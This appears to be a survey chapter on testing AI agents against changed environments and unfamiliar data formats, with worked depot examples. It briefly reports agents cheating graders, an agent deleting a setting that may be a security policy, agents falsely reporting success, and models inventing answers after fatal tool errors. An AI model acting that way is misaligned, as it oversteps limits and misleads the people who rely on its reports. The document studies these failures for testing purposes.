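An agent's plan depends on many assumptions that its instructions never mention, such as which programs exist and which folders it can write to. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI, a pipeline that finds one of these assumptions and makes it false. It works with agents that type commands into a terminal. Each task has an instruction, an automatic grader, and an environment of files, programs and settings, and AGNI changes only the environment.

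In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it on the server. AGNI turns a task like this into a test of adaptation in five steps:

1. Find a successful run. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes.

2. List the assumptions. GPT-5.5 then reads the runs and lists what they relied on without being told. They can concern what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds. In the server task, successful runs relied on `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out.

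3. Break one assumption. The pipeline proposes up to five changes for each relevant kind of assumption and drops duplicates and impractical ideas. Here, it adds a script that intercepts `nohup` and refuses to start the server. The agent can still start the server directly.

4. Check the old and new solutions. The original reference solution must fail in the changed environment, and a newly written one must pass. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least one of eight fresh attempts without being told about the change.

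5. Read the new runs. GPT-5.5 confirms that every successful run dealt with the change. AGNI rejects the item if any run tried to cheat the grader.

GPT-5.4-mini attempted the changed server task several times. In one run, it got the message "Operation not permitted", read the log, identified `nohup` as the cause and started the server without it. It then checked that the server responded and passed all three tests. In another run, it got the same message but kept trying commands that included `nohup`. It never got the server working and failed all three tests.

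### Results for seven models

The final test sets contain 140 pairs of tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, three collections of terminal tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed on two of the collections:

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
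|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

A good score on the original tasks did not guarantee a good score on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by 1.8 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by 12.8 points on the changed versions.

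Singh and colleagues use three measures. Let P_base be the pass rate on the original tasks, P_novel the pass rate on the changed tasks, and P_disc the pass rate on the changed tasks when the instruction states exactly what has changed but not what to do about it. Then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel,

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel,

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed tasks and 71% of the changed tasks with disclosure. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 21/30 = 0.7.

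An agent's adaptation gap can't be larger than its original score, so comparing agents requires both numbers. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3, but Mistral-Large-3 started with only 21.1. It lost about two thirds of its original successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two fifths.

On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered 72% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Telling an agent about a known change is therefore an easy remedy, and an organisation that already writes release notes for its staff could give them to the agent too. Disclosure did not close the whole gap, so some changed tasks remain harder even when the agent knows what is different.

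### Recognising a change and acting on it

It would be natural to conclude that agents fail because they don't notice the change, but the records of their runs suggest otherwise. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, read the runs on changed tasks turn by turn and marked how far each agent got:

| Share of runs that reached each stage (%) | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
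| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised the approach | 77.5 | 47.1 |

Grok-4.20 recognised a change about as often as GPT-5.5, but worked out the cause and tried something else much less often. The models that adapted poorly also repeated failed commands more often. They used less than one extra turn on changed tasks, while the models that adapted well used 1.4 to 2.2.

Some failures occurred because the agent did not check its result. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and a hidden setting made the finished program look for a missing database file. GPT-5.5 built the program without errors in two runs. In one, it then launched the program, traced the startup error to the setting and fixed the problem. In the other, it only confirmed that the program file existed, and the grader could not start the program.

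More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort and scored almost 4 points lower at high effort.

### Why the gap is not a failure rate

As with BOSS, selection inflates the adaptation gap. AGNI keeps a change only if it breaks the original reference solution, whereas most software updates probably leave an agent's usual method intact. The final sets also deliberately mix easy and hard tasks, small and large effects, and more and less plausible changes, regardless of how often each occurs in practice. A gap of 30 points therefore does not mean that an agent will fail 30% more often at work.

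To estimate how much such changes lower an agent's overall success rate at one site, a tester needs to know how often they happen. If they affect 2% of the tasks at the maintenance depot and lower the agent's success rate on those tasks by 30 points, its overall success rate falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. The measured loss will apply to the depot more directly if the tester draws changes at random from the depot's own change log, including the harmless ones.

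The loss on affected tasks could also be larger than AGNI's results suggest. The pipeline makes one change at a time and discards any change that GPT-5.5 can't overcome in eight attempts. A real site may have two faults at once, or a fault with no solution. Singh and colleagues warn that their results don't show that models can adapt reliably to several changes or in very long tasks.

The selection also affects comparisons between models. Items entered the test only if GPT-5.5 had solved them at least once, which probably inflates its scores. The changes did matter to the other models, since between 91% and 99% of their runs reached the changed component and at most 2.7% succeeded by avoiding it. Part of the gap may still reflect added difficulty, because a changed task usually takes more steps.

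### Training on examples or by trial and error

Developers usually train agents either by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example runs, or by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for good results. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in an artificial environment called OpenAgent. The tasks involve using tools to look up places and do simple calculations.

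The researchers trained both versions until they did well under stable conditions. They then changed the users' requests, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject area. For example, they replaced a tool's name with a random code, kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool, or made a tool's reply direct the agent to a replacement.

The version trained on examples often chose tools by name and ignored the new description. When a reply contained an instruction to use another tool, it tended to carry on as if the first tool had worked. The reinforcement-learning version followed such instructions much better. Both did badly when they had to use two tools in the reverse of the training order, even though the new order was in the documentation.

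Neither version reliably stopped when a task became impossible. After a fatal error with no alternative tool, the version trained on examples usually answered as if nothing had happened. The other version often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that assume every problem has a solution.

They improved the supervised version by disturbing 30% of its example runs. Some disturbed runs contained an unexpected reply followed by a correction, some ended in a fatal error and a refusal, and some used reworded tool names and descriptions. The loss in accuracy shrank from 50.4 to 4.1 points with a forbidden tool under a familiar name, from 45.3 to 5.3 points with a redirection to another tool, and from 28.0 to 9.8 points with reversed tool order. The model refused 99.6% of the tasks with fatal errors, up from 0.2%.

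Training on each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the corresponding weakness. Training on fatal errors alone raised the refusal rate to 99.2%, but the agent still lost 36.5 points when a tool redirected it. Training on unexpected replies alone cut that loss to 3.2 points, but the refusal rate was only 1.7%. Teaching an agent to recover from errors therefore doesn't teach it when to stop, and a site needs to test both abilities.

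### Does reinforcement learning carry over?

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning transferred much less well to entirely new environments than the method's advantage in OpenAgent might suggest. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments (a web shop, a search task, a household simulation, a crafting game and a grid world) and tested them in the other four.

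Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training, but in the others they rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. These changes varied widely. Training on the search task raised the larger model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks reward well-chosen search terms. Training in the grid world lowered it to 10.3. Xi and colleagues traced the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of valid actions that the grid world supplies at every step.

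Training in several environments one after another largely preserved earlier skills. The larger model scored 86.5 in the web shop after training there, and 86.3 in the same shop after further training in the crafting game. Its results in unfamiliar environments still depended on which environments it had trained in and in what order. A buyer can learn little about performance in a new workplace from a developer's report of large gains from agent training, unless the tests include environments left out of the training.

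### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues used AGNI to make training tasks as well as tests. They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on pairs from Endless Terminals that shared no tasks with the training data. Here, GRPO and ECHO are two methods of training agents:

| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
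| Original tasks only, with GRPO | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Original tasks only, with ECHO | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 |
| Original tasks and changed versions of other tasks, with GRPO | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Original tasks and changed versions of the same tasks, with GRPO | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| The same pairs, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

With GRPO, replacing half of the ordinary tasks with changed ones more than doubled the score on changed tasks and barely lowered the score on the originals. In the last row, the agent also labels each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which raised both scores further. Adding rewards for particular patterns of these actions raised the score on changed tasks by less than one point at best, and one version lowered it to 25.1%.

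The table also shows that the gap alone can be misleading. The model trained on pairs has almost the same gap as the starting model but passes four times as many changed tasks. ECHO widened the gap by 13 points but more than tripled the score on changed tasks without training on any of them.

Much of the benefit may be limited to the kinds of tasks and changes that the pipeline produces. On TB-Lite, training on pairs raised the score on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

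### Newer models and hidden rules

More recent models have played games whose rules they could not have known beforehand. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 20 new text games, some deliberately counterintuitive. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use its experience from earlier rounds.

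The table shows scores averaged over the games. "Best" is the highest score a player reached in a game, and "average" covers all rounds:

| Player | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Top five human players of each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |

The researchers emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. But they selected those people after the fact, from 21 to 30 students per game, which makes the comparison demanding for the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the average of the top five people on both measures, and its average score was higher than that of even the best human players.

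These results measure how well agents learn, not how much performance they lose, because the games have no familiar version to compare against. However, ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout from round to round while keeping the same rules. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when the same situation repeated, but by only 2.2 when it changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Some agents had remembered where a successful choice appeared on the menu instead of why it worked.

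A model could know the rules and still fail. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but it gave early guests the first suitable room and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. Scores also depended on the agent software. GPT-5.6-Sol's best score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own program. A site should therefore test scenarios with the same agent software that its staff will use.

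### Scenarios with legal and operational constraints

In operational settings, the quickest way to reach a goal may break a rule. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 military scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military law experts wrote the scoring checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war at 92.0% of the points where they applied, and Llama-3.2-3B at 31.0%. Violations mostly occurred when a model had failed to identify the relevant rule.

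WARBENCH is less useful as a test of unfamiliarity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for decision quality in open terrain and 0.80 in cities, but these are different scenarios with no matching familiar versions, so the city scenarios may be harder. Three of the nine models also judged all the answers, including their own. WARBENCH also reran the same scenarios with 20% to 80% of the sentences removed, which is closer to a paired test, but a missing sentence may have contained the fact that determines the right answer.

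### Writing scenario pairs for one site

A site can apply AGNI's logic by hand. For example, if the depot's agent has to reserve a hydraulic pump for aircraft 318 by 6 a.m., the grader checks only whether the stock record shows a confirmed reservation.

| Version | Instruction | What happens in the stock system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reserve a pump for aircraft 318 by 06:00 | The reserve command confirms the reservation at once |
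| Changed | Same as the original | The command replies "request received", and a supervisor has to approve it |
| Disclosed | Adds "Reservations now need a supervisor's approval" | Same as the changed version |

An agent that treats "request received" as success will report that the pump is reserved when it isn't. Before using the test item, testers should run the old sequence of commands to confirm that it now fails. As with any test item, a member of staff should also try the task first. In this case, they should use only the agent's tools, to check that they can find out how to request approval.

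Some obstacles are deliberate, so testers need to decide in advance which ones the agent may work around. In one AGNI task, a setting stopped Python's package installer from searching for new packages, and the successful agent deleted the setting. On the depot's computers, the same setting could be a security policy, in which case deleting it would be a violation even if the installation then worked. For each run, the depot's grader should record both whether the agent reserved the pump and whether it broke any rules, such as by approving its own request or taking a pump held for another aircraft. If the rules leave no way to reserve the pump, the agent should clearly tell the supervisor that it has not been reserved.

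## Testing unfamiliar data formats

Software that the user never sees usually opens the user's file, turns the contents into text and determines how much of that text the model receives. An error at any of these steps can look like a failure of the model. Testers can find such errors by giving a system the same facts in several formats and comparing its answers.

It helps to distinguish familiar formats from private ones. Every current model's training data includes CSV files (plain-text tables with commas between the values), though perhaps none containing a patient's history. A company's own message syntax may not appear there at all.

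### From upload to answer

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, divide a document's path into four stages: reading the file, organising its contents as text, reasoning, and output. Long documents also need splitting into passages. Here is how an invented stock file or log could lose or change its meaning along the way:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
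|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software opens the file and extracts its contents | An unquoted comma in "Pump, hydraulic" pushes every later value into the wrong column; on a scanned page, the software reads a 3 as an 8 |
| Conversion to text | Software writes the contents as a string | Part number 00417 becomes the number 417 |
| Splitting | Software divides long text into passages | Later rows of a table lose their headings; a log error ends up in a different passage from its cause |
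| Model input | The model reads the question and the selected text | The model reads 030426 in a house message as 4 March instead of 3 April |
| Output | The model writes an answer, often for another program | A missing bracket stops the next program from reading it |

When a user copies a table from a basic PDF reader, the clipboard receives the words and numbers but almost nothing about the rows and columns, as Khaitan and Tiwari (2026) explain in *LIFT*. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, a 2025 survey, reports that long or multiple tables often exceed a model's input limit, so the software cuts them short. Zhang and colleagues had to leave Excel files out of their study because Google's system returned parsing errors. A shifted column is harder to notice than an error message because the model can still give a fluent wrong answer.

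To find the faulty step, a tester can save the text after each one and compare it with the original file. Hosted services often hide this intermediate text, but the tester can paste the same content into the prompt instead. If the pasted version works and the uploaded file doesn't, the file handling is the likely cause.

### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a program's outputs have the right relation to one another, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output for each input. For example, shuffling a list of invoices should not change their total. For documents, the relation is that the same content in a different format should lead to the same decision. A test has five steps:

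1. Write the facts of each case as one neutral record of field names and values.

2. Use a program to generate every format from that record. Each version should follow the normal conventions of its format, so a CSV file should have each value in its own cell.

3. Convert each version back and compare it with the record, field by field. If anything differs, the item is invalid.

4. Submit every version several times with identical instructions.

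5. Compare the decisions.

The third step matters because an error caused by a lost fact would look like a failure to read the format. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check 20 randomly chosen sets of files, who found no differences in meaning. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty sets could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14), but a program can check every set.

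A system that gives the same wrong answer in every format also passes a metamorphic test, so some items still need an answer key.

Zhang and colleagues test three relations. Let D(x, f) be the decision on content x in format f, and E(x, f) the set of facts that the system cites for it. For any two formats f₁ and f₂:

- Decision: D(x, f₁) = D(x, f₂).
- Evidence: the overlap between E(x, f₁) and E(x, f₂) is at least 0.3.
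- Stability: if repeated runs all agree in f₁, they also all agree in f₂, and vice versa.

Overlap is the number of kinds of fact that both answers cite, divided by the number that either cites. If one answer cites age, symptoms and test results while another cites age, job and marital status, the overlap is 1/5 = 0.2, which breaks the second relation. The third relation doesn't detect items with erratic answers in every format, because those items satisfy it.

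### The study of 48,000 runs

The researchers tested four commercial *workflows*, each a model together with its provider's file handling. They took 250 cases from each of four datasets: medical exam questions (MedQA), records with personal and health details (Construct), decisions about people that might reveal discrimination (DiscrimEval), and predictions of credit card default. Each workflow processed every case three times in each of four formats (plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV), for a total of 48,000 runs.

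The table shows how often each relation failed, as a percentage of cases averaged over the four datasets:

| Workflow and model | Decision | Evidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | 41.33 | 28.90 | 67.94 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.81 | 23.45 | 46.20 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.69 | 23.40 | 17.03 |
| Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 49.49 | 24.83 | 50.16 |
| Average | 41.33 | 25.14 | 45.33 |

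In 36.44% of the cases where the evidence changed, the decision stayed the same, so testing only the decisions would have missed the change. One credit record described a 50-year-old married man with a single late payment in six months. Google's workflow predicted default when the record was in Markdown, citing the late payment and the balance. When the same record was in JSON, it predicted no default and cited his age, gender and marital status. The cited facts may not have determined the answer, but a reviewer who relied on them would have seen two different justifications.

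Two of the datasets have answer keys, which show whether the changes did any harm. The next table compares CSV with plain text:

| Workflow | MedQA: accuracy change (points) | MedQA: decisions changed (%) | Construct: accuracy change (points) | Construct: decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −52.34 | 65.70 | −28.76 | 29.78 |
| Anthropic | −25.20 | 74.27 | −11.63 | 22.86 |
| Google | −1.21 | 14.15 | −3.75 | 13.92 |
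| Alibaba | +1.60 | 20.05 | −56.00 | 56.00 |

The largest loss is 56.00 points, for Alibaba's workflow on Construct. The paper's abstract gives 53.63%, but its results table and main text support the higher figure.

CSV was not always the worst format. Alibaba's workflow did slightly better on MedQA with CSV than with plain text, but lost 16.56 points with JSON. Two formats can also produce similar average scores but many different answers. Anthropic's workflow scored 55.43% on MedQA with Markdown and 57.16% with JSON, but its decisions differed between them in 16.14% of cases.

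These results are weak evidence about current systems, since all four models are well behind today's best. An exam question is an unusual thing to put in a CSV file, so the MedQA losses are weaker evidence about office work than the losses on Construct, whose records have natural columns. Zhang and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so the losses could come from the file handling, the models or both.

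### How much is ordinary variation?

The 41.33% figure for changed decisions overstates the effect of format because it includes disagreement between repeated runs on the same file in the same format. The stability relation can fail only if repeated runs disagree in at least one format, so such disagreement occurred in at least 45.33% of cases. It occurred even though the researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.

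Random variation can't explain all the differences between formats, though. On MedQA, OpenAI's workflow changed only 1.87% of its decisions between plain text and Markdown, but 65.70% between plain text and CSV. Random variation alone also wouldn't lower the accuracy of Alibaba's workflow by 56 points.

Consistency across repeated runs also depends on the format. On Construct, OpenAI's workflow gave the same decision in all three runs for more than 95% of cases in plain text, Markdown or JSON, but for only 14% in CSV. Running each CSV file once would not have revealed this inconsistency.

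To separate the two effects, a tester can run every item at least twice in each format. Let d(A, B) be the share of items on which a run in format A and a run in format B disagree, and d(A, A) the share on which two runs in format A disagree. Then

excess disagreement = d(A, B) − [d(A, A) + d(B, B)] / 2.

Suppose two plain-text runs give different answers on 2% of items, two CSV runs on 30%, and a plain-text run and a CSV run on 40%. The disagreement between formats exceeds the average disagreement within formats by 40 − (2 + 30)/2 = 24 percentage points. The 30% also belongs in the test report, because inconsistent answers to CSV files are a problem in themselves.

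### Familiar layouts inside the prompt

Differences between formats are usually smaller when the table goes directly into the prompt. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2025) tested 14 models on ten table datasets. Each table appeared in seven layouts, including HTML, CSV, JSON and Markdown. Each layout had five versions: unaltered, with shuffled rows, with shuffled columns, with added empty rows, and with rows and columns swapped. This gave 35 versions of each item.

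No layout was best overall. For a given model and dataset, the scores for the best and worst layouts differed by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.23, for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on a fact-checking test.

Scores on individual items varied far more. Even for the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best and worst of the 35 scores on an item differed by 0.30 on average. This measure makes models look fragile, since the range of 35 scores is wide even if each varies only a little. But the result is consistent with the finding about Anthropic's workflow, where many answers changed while the average barely moved.

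ToRR also shows that a comparison of models should use more than one layout. When each item was tested in only one layout, the ranking of the models depended heavily on which layout the researchers picked. Testing 50 items in two layouts ranked the models about as reliably as testing 100 items in one, which is useful when experts have time to write answers for only a few items.

More recent models gave a similar result in a different task. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries using descriptions of the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or a compact notation called TOON. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across formats, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.484). The gap between a model's best and worst formats was 1.8 to 5.4 points for the three strongest models and 9.8 to 20.1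 points for the five open models, so testing formats thoroughly matters more for a buyer who chooses a cheaper open model.

Layout can affect results before the language model reads anything, because many systems first search for the relevant table. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) reports that layout substantially affects which tables a search finds, and that the size of the effect depends on the search model. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) describes retrieval as broadly stable across six layouts. In its tests, one search model ranked the right table first for 18.6% of queries with the worst layout and 25.7% with the best, an increase of over a third. Even with the best layout, it failed to rank the right table first for most queries, so changing the layout would not have fixed the search.

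### Components trained on one layout

Much larger losses can occur when developers train part of a system on a single layout. Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*, built GRAB, a small trained component that gives a language model extra information about how a table's rows, columns and values are connected. The language model itself, Qwen3-4B, stays unchanged and also reads the table as text. The researchers trained GRAB with each dataset's usual layout, then switched the text to CSV or Markdown. Finally, they trained new versions on those layouts. The table shows accuracy in percent:

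| Dataset | Usual layout | CSV, unseen | CSV, after training on it | Markdown, unseen | Markdown, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructQA | 84.80 | 45.73 | 85.53 | 67.53 | 87.40 |
| HiTab | 74.49 | 67.99 | 70.90 | 73.74 | 72.41 |
| MultiHierTT | 21.55 | 13.79 | 17.15 | 14.94 | 18.30 |
| MMQA | 31.10 | 26.32 | 28.47 | 29.43 | 31.58 |

Scores on StructQA fell by 39 points when the data came in a CSV layout the model had not seen in training. Training on CSV reversed the whole drop on StructQA but only part of it on MultiHierTT. Differences of two or three points mean little here, since five training runs with the usual layout scored between 84.80 and 89.66 on StructQA.

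Qwen3-4B has certainly seen CSV before. Without GRAB, it scored 24.26 on StructQA in the usual layout and 20.67 in CSV, a loss of less than 4 points. The large loss with GRAB arose because CSV was outside the distribution of GRAB's training data. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on one export format runs the same risk if that format later changes.

LIFT offers a way to reduce this risk. Khaitan and Tiwari compared two systems for rebuilding tables from the jumbled text produced by copying them from a PDF. One is a small model fine-tuned for the whole job. In the other, GPT-4o makes a first attempt and a fine-tuned small model repairs it. They then tested both systems on two kinds of input absent from the fine-tuning data: CSV files with mixed separators and stray text, and clean JSON. Scores measure similarity to the correct table, where 1 is a perfect match.

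With Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) as the small model, the small model alone and the pipeline scored about the same on clipboard text (0.887 and 0.880). On the broken CSV files, the small model alone fell to 0.643, while the pipeline scored 0.844. The pipeline did better on broken CSV with all six small models tested. On JSON, each approach scored higher with three of the six. The new inputs came from 100 sampled tables, excluding those with merged cells, so the drops from the clipboard scores are approximate.

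Both systems did worse on clean JSON than on clipboard text, although JSON specifies which column each value belongs to. Khaitan and Tiwari point out that a few lines of ordinary code could have converted the JSON. When a format has fixed rules, a conventional program usually converts it more safely than a language model does.

### Formats the model has not seen

Testing models on new notations gives some idea of how they handle syntax that is rare or absent in their training data. TOON and TRON are recent alternatives to JSON that use fewer tokens and so cost less to process. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, used them in place of JSON to describe tools to agents and return the tools' results. They tested four open models, one of them in two modes, on four benchmarks.

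Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy dropped the most, from 89% with JSON to 53% with TOON on part of a function-calling benchmark. The model still wrote its tool calls in JSON, so the loss came from reading the new notation. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that the model had seen little TOON in training, but they did not test this. On another benchmark, though, the same model gained 13 points with TOON.

Models also had trouble writing unfamiliar formats. When software could not read an agent's tool call, the agent had to reason and try again, and over many turns the extra text often cancelled the token savings. Consistent with this, Kutschka and Geiger cite *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026), which found that models without exposure to TOON produced less correct structure, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

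Average accuracy also may not show the extra work that an unfamiliar format causes. In McMillan's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find one entry in a large TOON file, compared with 3 in YAML, because it kept trying search patterns from familiar formats. Claude Opus 4.5 never needed more than 4. Testers should therefore record the number of steps and the cost as well as the answers.

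There is less direct evidence on private logs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, finds that much of the research relies on a few public datasets, especially HDFS (from a distributed storage system) and BGL (from a supercomputer). Real logs mix several sources, change with each software version and often can't be understood without tickets or manuals. The review warns that results from public datasets alone may overstate how ready a method is for industrial use.

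In *DeepParse* (2026), a language model writes rules for separating the fixed part of a log message from the values that vary. The researchers made the test more realistic by training on earlier messages and testing on later ones, which included message types the system had not seen. It handled these well, but the data was still public. The researchers advise organisations to check the system on their own logs before using it, and expect that a major software upgrade may require new rules.

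For a private format, a site can split its own messages by date in the same way and test the model on the later ones with no explanation, with the format guide, and with the guide plus one decoded example. The last two are disclosed conditions. As with local jargon, a wrong answer without the guide may only reflect missing information. If errors remain with both the guide and an example, converting the messages before passing them to the model is safer.

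### One record in three layouts

Suppose the maintenance depot has two hydraulic pumps with part number 00417 in bay 7, and their next inspection is due on 3 April 2026. A model asked "Today is 10 March 2026. Is the inspection overdue?" should answer no.

Plain text:

`Part 00417, hydraulic pump. Bay 7. Quantity 2. Next inspection due 3 April 2026.`

CSV:

```
part_no,description,bay,quantity,inspection_due
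00417,"Pump, hydraulic",7,2,2026-04-03
```

House message:

`STK/00417/PUMP HYD/B7/Q2/I030426`

The CSV version can be corrupted in two ways. If a program drops the quotation marks, the row has six values for five headings. The bay number ends up in the quantity column, the quantity ends up under the inspection date, and the date has no heading. If the program treats the part number as a quantity, 00417 becomes 417, which might be a different part. A model may still recognise the date and answer the inspection question correctly, and the changed part number doesn't affect that question. The test therefore also needs questions about the quantity and the exact part number.

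In the house message, the depot writes dates as day, month and year. A model that reads the date in American order will interpret 030426 as 4 March 2026 and answer that the inspection is overdue. A model that puts the year first will interpret it as 26 April 2003 and give the same wrong answer. Adding the line "I = next inspection, DDMMYY" to the format guide is enough to prevent both errors.

A second record with the date 040326 catches systems that always answer no. Its inspection was due on 4 March, so the right answer is yes, but a system that reads the date in American order gets 3 April and answers no. Testers should run both records at least twice in each layout, with and without the guide for the house message.

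If the system fails only on the uploaded CSV file, the tester can paste the two CSV lines into the prompt. A correct answer then suggests that the file handling caused the failure. If the system fails on the house message without the guide but succeeds with it, the system needs the guide more than a better model.

### Comparing the remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce disagreement between formats without changing the model. One converts every file to whichever format had worked best for that workflow and task. The other runs the same file three times and takes the majority decision. On MedQA and Construct, conversion reduced disagreement by 44.21 points and voting reduced it by 7.08.

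The first figure doesn't show that conversion improved accuracy. Conversion removed nearly all of the disagreement on those two datasets, which had averaged about 44.3%, but this was bound to happen once every file arrived in the same format, even a bad one. The accuracy figures are more informative. On Construct, converting from CSV to Markdown raised the accuracy of OpenAI's workflow from 69.93% to 98.67%.

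Voting triples the number of runs and helps only when most of them give the right answer. Voting increased disagreement between formats by 4.27 points for Alibaba's workflow on MedQA.

Organisations that can fine-tune a model can train it on several formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, using question formats rather than file formats. They wrote each question as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, and counted how often a model got all four right. Training on all four formats raised this share from 12.08% to 19.61% for GLM4-9B. Additional training on multiple-choice questions alone left it at 12.09%, so the gain came from the variety of formats. Rewriting only the 30% of questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats raised the share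 to 17.75%, about three quarters of the full improvement.

| Remedy | Main result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a tested format | 69.93% → 98.67% accuracy (OpenAI, Construct) | The converter has to read the original correctly |
| Majority of three runs | 7.08 points less disagreement between formats | It can't correct an error that most runs share |
| Training on the new layout | 45.73% → 85.53% accuracy (GRAB, StructQA in CSV) | Each new layout may need more training |
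| Training on several question formats | 12.08% → 19.61% right in all four formats (GLM4-9B) | It may not carry over to file formats |

Converting the data to another format is usually the best remedy to try first, because it takes little work and the output is easy to check. The site should choose the format using one batch of items, measure the improvement on another, and repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model or its file handling. It should also test the converter on real exports, since the study used clean files and a depot's exports may have missing headings or unquoted commas.

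## Measuring the loss of performance

Researchers have no standard way to report how much performance a model loses on unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and Mishra (2025) surveyed the field in *Robustness in Large Language Models* and found no unified set of measures. For a single site, four accuracy-based measures are enough for most decisions.

### Four measures from one test

Suppose the maintenance depot has 200 paired items, each written once in plain language and once in depot shorthand. A model gets 176 right in plain language and 148 in shorthand. (These figures, like all the depot's figures below, are invented.)

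| Measure | Calculation | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the shifted set | 148 / 200 | 74% | Is the system good enough for this work? |
| Gap | 88% − 74% | 14 points | Is it worth fixing the unfamiliar wording? |
| Relative drop | 14 / 88 | 16% | Which of several systems keeps most of its performance? |
| Worst-group score | Lowest score in any group chosen beforehand | 52.5% | Which work should stay with people for now? |

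For the last measure, the depot split the shorthand items by document type. The model got 82 of 100 fault reports right, 45 of 60 parts requests and 21 of 40 handover notes. The 74% average doesn't show that the model failed on almost half of the handover notes.

A worst-group score is usually too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true score were 74% in each of ten groups of 20 items, the lowest measured score would typically be just under 60%. Testers should therefore use a few large groups and confirm a bad result on new items.

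The relative drop can also understate the effect on staff who have to catch the errors. Here, a drop of 16% corresponds to a rise from 24 to 52 errors, which more than doubles their workload.

### A small gap can accompany a poor system

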